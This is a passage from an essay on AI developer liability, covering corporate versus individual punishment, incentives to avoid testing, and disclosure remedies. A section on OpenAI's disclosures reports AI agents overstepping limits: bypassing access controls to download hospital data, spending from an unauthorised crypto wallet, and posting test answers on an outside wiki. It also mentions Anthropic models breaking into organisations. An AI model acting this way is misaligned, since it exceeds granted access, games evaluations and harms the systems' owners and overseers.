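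Legislators would struggle to keep detailed minimum requirements up to date, and a bad requirement could make companies spend money on useless tests. Legislators would probably have to start with a few basic requirements, such as testing for dangerous abilities both before a model is used heavily inside the company and before it is released, and let a regulator add more.

If companies were punished as heavily for breaking promises that went beyond the minimum as for falling below it, they would make fewer such promises. But ignoring these breaches would make the promises worthless to governments and customers who had relied on them. The best compromise is to let a company withdraw an extra promise openly and penalise it for breaking one in secret. Punishing lies would discourage promises much less, because a company that cannot keep its promise can still tell the truth about it.

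California and New York nearly have this rule already. A large developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. It could apparently drop the weapons check on the morning of a launch and not tell the public until a month later. Requiring it to publish the change before relying on it would add very little work.

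## Should the company be punished, or the people who run it?

When a court fines a developer, its shareholders bear the cost, though few of them will have known about the offence. The managers responsible may have left by then and kept their bonuses. Prosecuting the managers would target the punishment more precisely, but in a large company it is often hard to find one person who made the decision.

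### What a sentence can do to a company

In 2010 a gas pipeline owned by PG&E, the Californian power company, exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. A federal jury convicted PG&E of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing the investigation. The maximum fine was only $3m, but the judge also put the company on probation for five years under an independent monitor, and ordered it to advertise its conviction on television and in newspapers. Another judge later barred it from paying dividends until it cleared trees away from its power lines as the law required.

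Even this did not reform PG&E. During the probation its equipment started more fires, including one for which the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter. When the probation ended in 2022, the judge called the company "a continuing menace to California".

Courts usually attempt much less when they sentence an organisation. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in the 2025 fiscal year. They put 76% on probation but ordered only 16% to set up a compliance programme. The median fine was $500,000. Two thirds of the organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and only 7% were publicly traded.

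A convicted company can also lose its government customers. American agencies can bar it from federal contracts, usually for up to three years. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, public bodies must generally reject a bidder with a recent conviction for corporate manslaughter, fraud or bribery, unless they are satisfied that the problem is unlikely to recur. A developer that sells to defence ministries and health services might fear exclusion more than a fine.

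Slabe argues that damages only transfer money, while a conviction condemns the company and can support an order to withdraw a model. But civil law can also force a company to change. In 2019, Facebook had to pay a $5bn civil penalty, create a privacy committee on its board and accept outside assessments for 20 years. A conviction mainly adds condemnation and the consequences of a criminal record.

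### Why many large cases end without a conviction

Companies can often avoid a conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement, like the one Cruise signed over its false crash report. According to *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* (Arlen and Kahan, 2017), the company usually pays a penalty, admits the facts and helps the investigation. It may also have to change its compliance programme or governance. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, except that prosecutors do not file a charge in court. Walmart signed one in 2019 over foreign bribery offences and paid $137m. It put the cost of its internal investigations and better compliance at more than $900m.

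Prosecutors offer these agreements partly because they fear destroying the company. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shredded documents about its client Enron. It collapsed after its indictment and conviction in 2002, and thousands of employees who had nothing to do with Enron lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Diamantis thinks in *Clockwork Corporations* (2018) that this fear leads to too little punishment.

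The fear that a conviction will destroy a company may be exaggerated. *Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) cites a study of companies convicted between 2001 and 2010, which found that none went out of business as a result. However, prosecutors may have given the companies most likely to fail agreements instead of seeking convictions.

Agreements also save both sides a trial, and let prosecutors demand reforms and check whether the company makes them. Shirley compared two groups of American public companies between 2003 and 2018: those that signed agreements and those that pleaded guilty. Companies with agreements were less likely to face another federal prosecution, but more likely to break regulations. Prosecutors had chosen which companies got agreements, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Shirley also cites evidence that companies commit fewer violations while a monitor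 is watching and more once the monitor leaves.

Prosecutors have tended to use agreements in bigger cases. In 2021 the average agreement brought in about $142m, compared with about $11m for other settlements, according to Haugh and McCartney (2024). But guilty pleas have become more common in the largest cases. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) counts 248 guilty pleas among 331 federal corporate resolutions from 2022 to 2025, and finds that every resolution worth $1bn or more in those years included one.

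England has had deferred prosecution agreements, which a judge must approve, since 2014. They cover only economic crimes such as fraud and bribery, so a developer could not use one to settle a charge of corporate manslaughter.

### Can a fine be large enough?

In *No Soul to Damn*, Coffee (1981) argues that fines have the same limit that Shavell found with damages, and calls it the deterrence trap. If a company with $10m could gain $1m by breaking the law, no fine it could pay would deter it once the chance of conviction fell below 10%. In practice, 23 of the 110 organisations that US federal courts sentenced in the 2025 fiscal year could not pay their whole fine, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter Eight Sentencing Components*.

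A fine that the company can barely pay also falls on other people. Shareholders and lenders lose money, employees may lose their jobs, and customers may face higher prices. Coffee thinks judges keep fines low because they know this.

Some economists reply that shareholders *should* lose money, because they would then make managers obey the law. Coffee doubted this in 1981, because managers can hide offences from the company and may have their own reasons to commit them. Suppose the company has a 40% chance of being convicted if a manager breaks a safety rule, but the manager has a 50% chance of missing a profit target and being dismissed if he obeys it. He may break the rule even though the company would be better off if he obeyed it.

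Since then, shareholders have become more powerful. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, points out that institutions such as pension funds and asset managers now own more than 70% of the shares in large American companies. Together they could replace almost any board, so he has little sympathy for the claim that fines punish innocent, powerless shareholders. But a fund that owns shares in 10,000 companies loses very little when one of them is fined, and gains very little by watching it closely. Shareholders also have less influence at technology companies whose founders keep most of the votes.

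The fines are also too small to get their attention. Coffee cites a finding that fines on public companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of the company's market value. For a developer worth $300bn, that would be $120m. Facebook's share price rose 1.8% on the day its $5bn penalty was announced. Investors had probably been expecting a penalty, so the rise does not show that the penalty cost them nothing. Much of the damage to a company's share price comes earlier, when the scandal becomes public.

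Coffee's solution is an "equity fine", which the company pays in new shares instead of cash. Suppose the $300bn developer has only $5bn in cash and the right fine is $10bn. The court could order it to issue new shares amounting to a thirtieth of the company to a fund for victims. The existing shareholders would own less of the company, but the company would keep the cash it needs to pay its staff. An equity fine would suit AI developers whose shares are worth far more than their cash reserves. It would not help if the scandal had made the shares worthless.

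### Making individuals answer

The threat of prison can deter executives when a fine on the company does not, but prosecutors struggle to convict senior people. Coffee explains that if a junior manager pays bribes abroad, senior managers who suspected it but never encouraged it will probably escape conviction. Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, describes research that found executives are 23% less likely to be prosecuted than other people who commit similar white-collar crimes. One reason is that cases against executives take more work and stronger evidence. O'Sullivan (2022) notes that no high-ranking executive went to jail over the 2008 financial crisis.

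Legislators and courts have sometimes made such convictions easier, by punishing senior people for failing to prevent an offence.

| Law | Who can be convicted | What the prosecution must show | Maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US food and drug law, under *Dotterweich* and *Park* | An officer with the authority to prevent the violation | The violation happened and the officer did not prevent or correct it | One year for a first offence |
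| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | A senior manager whom the company has named to the regulator, Ofcom | The company broke its duty to give Ofcom information, and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this | Two years for the most serious forms |
| Workplace manslaughter in Victoria, Australia | An employer or a company officer | A grossly negligent breach of a safety duty caused a death | 25 years |

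In *United States v Dotterweich* (1943), a company in Buffalo had repackaged and shipped drugs that were mislabelled or below strength. The jury convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, but could not agree about the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. There was no proof that he knew anything was wrong, but the Court held that having a "responsible share" in the shipment was enough.

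*United States v Park* (1975) applied this rule to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse a year later, and wrote to Park about the second. He asked his staff to deal with it, but inspectors still found signs of rodents in 1972. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to fix the problem. An officer can raise the defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation, and the prosecution must then prove that he was not.

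A conviction without proof of a guilty mind is easier to accept when the penalty is a small fine, like Park's $250, than when it is prison. In 2015 a judge sentenced Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company, to three months each after its eggs gave nearly 2,000 people salmonella. Neither had admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated, but an appeal court upheld the sentences, partly because the two men had known about unsanitary conditions on their farms.

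The Online Safety Act is fairer, because the manager knows in advance what to prevent. Ofcom can require a company to name a manager who is in a position to ensure that it answers a request for information properly. That manager can avoid liability by taking all reasonable steps to prevent an offence, even if the company still commits one.

Australian states and territories have the heaviest penalties. The maximum for an individual ranges from 20 years in Queensland to life in the Northern Territory, but actual sentences have been far lower. In 2020 a Queensland court fined the first company convicted of industrial manslaughter there A$3m after a reversing forklift killed a worker, and two directors received suspended sentences for recklessness. In 2022 Jeffrey Owen, who ran a small Queensland repair business, became the first individual convicted of the offence in the state, after a generator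 fell off his forklift and killed a friend who was helping him. He received five years, with release after 18 months. In Victoria's first case, in 2024, a court fined a small stonemasonry company and gave its director a community sentence for a lesser offence.

### Does punishment deter companies?

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), the best-known review of the evidence, combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of four approaches: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and several methods used together. Of the approaches used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and the results varied between studies. Using several methods together had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. The review recommends regular inspections combined with education or cooperation.

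This is weak support for relying on punishment, but it does not prove that punishment fails. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US government summary of an earlier version of the review, reports that ten studies of punitive sanctions found no significant effect on companies overall. Those studies compared companies at a single point in time, so they could easily have missed an effect if regulators punished the worst companies most. Courts have also rarely imposed penalties as large as Coffee thinks necessary.

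Newer research has not settled the question. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, studied a period when American prosecutions of companies and individuals became less likely but fines grew. Indirect evidence, such as consumer complaints and whistleblower tips, suggested that corporate misconduct was rising. This fits the idea that larger fines cannot make up for fewer prosecutions, but complaints can also increase because complaining gets easier. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time. Some companies offended repeatedly and others never did. But criminal sanctions were rare, and nobody knows how civil, regulatory and criminal cases together affect later offending.

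Britain's corporate manslaughter law has produced too few cases to measure any effect. It led to roughly 25 convictions in its first ten years, mostly with fines below £1m. One company, Mobile Sweepers, was fined £8,000 in 2014 because it had almost nothing left, while its director had to pay £183,000 for a safety offence. Sentencing guidelines introduced in 2016 allow fines of up to £20m for large companies, and more for very large ones. In 2021 a court fined Greenfeeds, an animal-feed company, £2m after two workers died in a tanker. The company's managing director was sentenced to 13 years in prison for manslaughter, which is likely to frighten other managers far more than the fine.

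### Who decided to release the model?

One person may control almost everything at a small company like Greenfeeds, but at a large AI developer, a decision to release a model passes through many people. Suppose a tester named Priya finds that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon in 3 of 40 trials. Her manager, Tom, does not want to delay the launch and reports that the results were "within expected limits". Elena, the head of safety, sends his summary to a release committee, which votes yes. Mark, the chief executive, signs the approval.

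In Coffee's account of companies, people tend to be most loyal to the team they work with, and a project team may hide bad safety findings from its superiors. A prosecutor who looked only at the top of the company could therefore miss the person who did the most wrong.

Tom is the easiest to blame, because he knew about the result and hid it. Priya did her job. Mark is harder to judge. Under a strict reading of *Park*, his authority to stop the release might be enough to convict him, but it would be unfair to imprison him for trusting an ordinary-looking report. The case against him would be much stronger if he had learned after the previous launch that managers were rewriting test results and done nothing about it.

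Legislators may want every AI developer to appoint a safety officer who is personally liable for unsafe releases. Whether that is fair depends on the officer's powers. If she can see the raw test results, delay a launch and go directly to the board, it is reasonable to hold her responsible for how she uses those powers. If she can only advise, she would be in much the same position as Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver in Uber's self-driving car, who was prosecuted while the company that designed the system was not. A good way to tell whether a safety officer has real power is to ask whether she has ever delayed a launch, and what happened to her afterwards.

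Even an officer with real power will block too many models if she faces prison for approving a dangerous one but no penalty for blocking a useful one. Good candidates may also refuse the job. It would be better to make her liable for specific tasks within her control, such as checking that required tests were done and that the regulator received the true results. The Online Safety Act takes this approach to information requests. Mark should remain responsible for giving her enough staff and authority, or he could escape blame simply by appointing her.

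British banking rules offer a way to divide this responsibility. Since 2016, banks have had to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A similar statement for AI developers would stop executives from claiming afterwards that a release was somebody else's decision.

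Sometimes there will be no individual to prosecute. Tom may have honestly believed that the three bad results were technical errors, and Elena and Mark may have had no reason to doubt him. The company could still be at fault for letting a manager with a launch deadline summarise the safety tests. In that case a civil penalty, or a failure-to-prevent offence if the harm was serious, is fairer than searching for an individual to convict.

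Coffee would also make senior managers give up their incentive pay while a convicted company is on probation. That would affect the people who could have watched more closely, without labelling any of them a criminal. Some would lose money for something they could not have prevented, but that is much easier to justify than sending them to prison for it. If the company's procedures were sound too, it should compensate the victims and nobody should be punished.

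## Does the threat of liability make developers hide what they know?

Punitive damages and most serious criminal charges depend on what a company or its managers knew. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by not finding out. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the worst side effects of liability.

### Why it can pay not to look

Ramakrishnan argues that companies already have commercial reasons not to test their products for dangers, because testing may force them to delay a launch or publish bad news. The prospect of a lawsuit gives them another reason, since the results can help a claimant show that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk. A company might also use its tests to prove that it was careful, but it can't be sure a jury will agree. Once it has found a danger, it has the same reasons not to study it further or tell anyone.

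Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals face this temptation too, but regulators can order them to test and report. AI developers face only a few recent and fairly limited reporting laws. The public also depends more on AI developers for information about risks, because they employ most of the leading experts and nobody yet understands some of the worst risks, such as a model that evades human control. Ramakrishnan thinks learning about these risks may be the most urgent task in governing AI, and that liability hinders it.

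Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, which will cost users $40m. For $5m it could investigate and make a partial repair that halves the harm. Without the company's records, users would recover half their losses under negligence and three quarters under strict liability, which would not require them to prove carelessness. With the records, they could prove everything. A jury might find that the partial repair was reasonable care, or it might find that the developer knowingly kept selling a dangerous product and add $20m in punitive damages.

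| | Developer does not look | Looks, and the jury approves | Looks, and the jury disapproves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to users | $40m | $20m | $20m |
| Developer's cost under negligence | $20m | $5m | $45m |
| Developer's cost under strict liability | $30m | $25m | $45m |

Looking for risks costs $5m and prevents $20m of harm, so the developer should do it. But under a negligence rule, looking is cheaper for the developer than not looking only if the chance that a jury finds the developer negligent is below 37.5%.

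Some legal rules already address deliberate ignorance. Failing to test can itself be negligent, although the claimant has to show what a test would have found. American courts also treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it was a copy. The Supreme Court held that someone who believes a fact is probably true, and deliberately avoids confirming it, counts as knowing it. This rule would cover a manager who cancelled a test for fear of the result, but not one who never suspected anything. English manslaughter law is weaker against deliberate ignorance, as the optometrist's successful appeal in *Rose* showed.

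### Would strict liability help?

Strict liability would not necessarily solve the problem, even though victims would not have to prove what the developer knew. In the example, it makes ignorance more expensive, but it also takes away most of the reward for care, because the developer pays for the remaining $20m of harm even if the jury approves of the repair. Looking is now cheaper than not looking only if the chance of a disapproving jury is below 25%. Other figures could favour strict liability, but a developer would still have to worry about punitive damages.

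Without punitive damages, looking would always be cheaper under strict liability, at $25m against $30m. But Ramakrishnan thinks abolishing them would be a serious loss, because compensation alone is often too small to make companies careful.

Strict liability can also give developers more reason to avoid creating evidence of what caused an injury. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs, which might later show that a hacker used the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, people can run the model on their own computers, and the hacker's victims may never learn which model was involved. A court applying negligence could blame the developer for choosing the riskier kind of release, but a court applying strict liability would not consider whether that choice was careless.

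Japan's nuclear operators were strictly liable for accidents, with no upper limit. Yet research cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry's governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. TEPCO, the plant's operator, estimated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach almost 16 metres, but gave its regulator that estimate only four days before the disaster. The damage was far more than TEPCO could pay, so this may be a failure of damages in general and not of strict liability in particular. Still, strict liability was not enough to make the company act on what it knew or share it promptly.

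### What a criminal investigation adds

Lawyers usually advise an employee who might face charges to say nothing. The privilege against self-incrimination allows this by letting people refuse to give answers that could help to convict them. An American jury may hold silence against a witness in a civil case, but not against the defendant in a criminal trial.

Only some legal systems let companies claim the privilege too. The United States does not. In *Braswell v United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must produce them even if doing so incriminates him. Australia's High Court also denied companies the privilege, in *Environment Protection Authority v Caltex* (1993). English law lets companies claim it, although many statutes take it away. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the EU's highest court held that a company under investigation for breaking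 competition law must supply facts and documents but need not admit the breach.

Florida's prosecutors can therefore demand OpenAI's documents, but may struggle to understand them if the people who wrote them refuse to talk. Companies can also keep some material confidential by having lawyers run internal investigations. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, insurers and technical investigators. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited who inside the company could see the findings. Fear of civil claims was enough to cause this, so ending prosecutions would not stop it.

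A prosecution can also delay the victims' claims. The modern English practice comes from *Jefferson v Bhetcha* (1979), in which a company sued a former employee over allegedly missing money. The employee was also being prosecuted and did not want to reveal a defence early. As Dyson explains, the Court of Appeal held that the right to silence was not a rule of civil law, and that the trial judge should not have paused the claim. A court can still pause a civil case, but whoever asks for the pause must show a real danger of injustice in the criminal case.

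Mr Justice Butcher found such a danger in *Aabar Holdings SARL v Glencore Plc* (2026). Shareholders had sued the mining company Glencore in 2022 for publishing misleading information, and expected a trial in October 2026. Prosecutors had since charged several individuals over related events, and their trial was due a year later. To avoid influencing the criminal jury, the civil court might have had to sit in private for half its trial and keep tens of thousands of documents confidential. Butcher postponed the civil trial until after the criminal one but let the parties continue to prepare for it. He thought the delay would do the shareholders little harm, because they were professional investors and could be compensated with interest.

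A bereaved family suing a developer would have a better argument for having its case heard before the criminal trial. According to Dyson, a judge in *Re DPR Futures* (1989) gave more weight to the possible losses of many small investors than to a real risk to the defendants' criminal trial. If a court did make the family wait, the public would also have to wait for information, because civil suits such as *Raine* are one of the main ways outsiders learn how developers make decisions.

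### OpenAI's 19 cases

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had voluntarily published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the four newest. In one, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data, after questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Either report would be useful to a claimant's lawyer.

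These reports are evidence against the strongest version of Ramakrishnan's argument. OpenAI searched its old records, found incidents it had not known about, and published them just months after Florida opened a criminal investigation into the company on another matter. All four new cases dated from June, but OpenAI did not discover three of them until August or September. The first delay in those three came from poor monitoring rather than concealment.

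However, OpenAI promised rules for such reports only after outsiders had exposed an incident it had kept to itself. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) explains that the company's agents had written about 18,000 posts on outside websites, mostly on a disused German wiki, where they shared answers to test questions. Visitors from OpenAI's own network looked at the wiki on June 21, and the posts stopped the next day. Independent researchers made the incident public in September. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as a research matter, not a security one. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with its first six reports, eleven days after acknowledging that it had not disclosed the incident.

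Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many cases it left out, so the 19 could be nearly all the cases or a small fraction. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported that the EU's AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

OpenAI also had fairly little to fear from prosecutors, because existing hacking offences are hard to apply to AI agents. Its reports show that a developer will admit to embarrassing incidents when the legal threat is weak and outsiders are watching, but not whether it would do so if each admission might lead to a conviction.

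### What happened when pilots could report safely

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding similar instructions. That airline had warned only its own pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up a confidential reporting system. Pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental rule violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty for it, although the FAA can still record the violation. A pilot whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years does not get this protection.

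The protection also excludes deliberate violations, accidents and crimes such as smuggling, though a pilot can safely report a mistake such as misreading an altitude. NASA passes information about crimes to the Justice Department and about accidents to the official investigators, with the names attached.

Earlier experience suggests that such promises matter. When the FAA offered immunity in 1968 for reports of near-collisions, the number of reports roughly tripled, and it fell after the agency withdrew the offer a few years later. Denmark protected confidential reports by law in 2001. Its air traffic control service received about 980 reports in the year after, up from 15 in the year before. Only 40 to 50 of the new reports concerned aircraft that had come too close together, so most of the increase was in less serious events. These comparisons are good evidence that protection produces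 more reports, but not direct evidence that it prevents crashes.

Pilots mainly fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to take, but AI developers also fear lawsuits and lost customers, which a regulator cannot prevent just by making a promise.

### What happened when hospitals admitted their mistakes

Hospitals also worry about lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began to investigate errors, tell patients what had gone wrong and offer compensation for poor care. If the care had been reasonable, they explained why and defended any claim. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims from 1995 to 2007, before and after the full programme began.

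| Michigan's hospitals | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The hospitals' liability costs also fell by more than half. But claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan at the time, and the study had no comparison group, so the programme may not have caused all of the improvement.

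Later studies are encouraging but less dramatic. Lambert and colleagues (2016) found that staff reports of incidents at the University of Illinois's hospital nearly doubled after a similar programme began, while claims fell by about half. Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted such programmes with similar hospitals that had not. Some of the four had better trends in new claims and legal costs, most other measures did not change significantly, and no hospital did worse.

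Many American states have tried the simpler approach of barring patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) studied these laws using data from a national malpractice insurer. They found no reduction in lawsuits against surgeons and an increase in lawsuits against other doctors. A patient may learn from an apology that somebody made a mistake, and can then look for other evidence. The hospital programmes probably worked better because patients also received an explanation and, when they deserved it, money.

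The evidence suggests that honesty is less likely to ruin a developer, but it may not fully apply to AI. Injured patients usually know that they are hurt and which hospital treated them, whereas two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. A developer may avoid a claim altogether by staying silent in such a case, so it has more to lose from honesty than a hospital does.

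### Comparing the remedies

The main ways to get more information out of developers affect careful and careless companies differently.

| Remedy | Careful developer | Careless developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected reporting | Can report near misses without giving claimants new evidence | Has found little to report, and may report a known danger just to gain protection |
| Mandatory reporting with penalties | Has more paperwork, but its rivals must report too | Must report what it finds, so it gains by finding less |
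| Reasonable-safeguards defence | Can use its records to avoid a conviction | Has no good records, or has records of warnings it ignored |
| Outside inspection | Loses time and some secrecy, but gains credible evidence of its care | May have to fix a danger before it hurts anyone |

Protected reporting would suit near misses best. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously, which suggests that some companies will tell a neutral body what they won't publish. The protection should cover the report but not the logs behind it, so that a victim could still prove a claim. As in aviation, it should exclude deliberate wrongdoing and false reports. Aviation also excludes accidents, but that exception would make less sense for AI. Investigators will examine a plane crash whether or not the pilot reports it, but nobody may investigate an AI agent's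 break-in if the developer stays silent.

Mandatory reporting works even when a company would rather keep quiet, but only if the company has looked for problems. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests extra damages for a developer that injures someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the injury. In the chatbot example under negligence, looking would be cheaper whatever the jury thought if the expected extra payment for not looking were more than $25m. The law would also have to respect individuals' right to silence. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), inspectors had compelled the former head of the brewer Guinness to answer questions, and prosecutors then used his answers at his trial. The European Court of Human Rights held that this made the trial unfair. A safety law can require an engineer to explain an incident, but prosecutors should not be able to use the explanation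 to convict them.

A reasonable-safeguards defence, like the one in a failure-to-prevent offence, lets a company benefit from keeping good records. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of a nuclear operator's governance can reduce its liability. But the defence also rewards companies for producing impressive records that nobody reads, and a company that ignored warnings has a strong reason to delete the records of them. The law would need to punish anyone who destroys test results, as well as require companies to keep them.

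Ramakrishnan wants independent inspectors with legal powers to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. One reason he gives for not waiting for lawsuits is that a developer that learns it has caused more harm than it can pay for may take even bigger risks, hoping to earn enough to survive before the victims win in court. Inspectors inside the company might find out in time to stop the developer.

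Good inspectors are hard to find, however. Many of the people who understand these models used to work for the developers, and some probably still own shares in them. Independent testers also rely on the companies for access, so they have a reason not to offend them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face incident and published their own report, but no law gave them a right to OpenAI's records. An inspector whom the company can neither choose nor turn away would be much better placed to report bad news.
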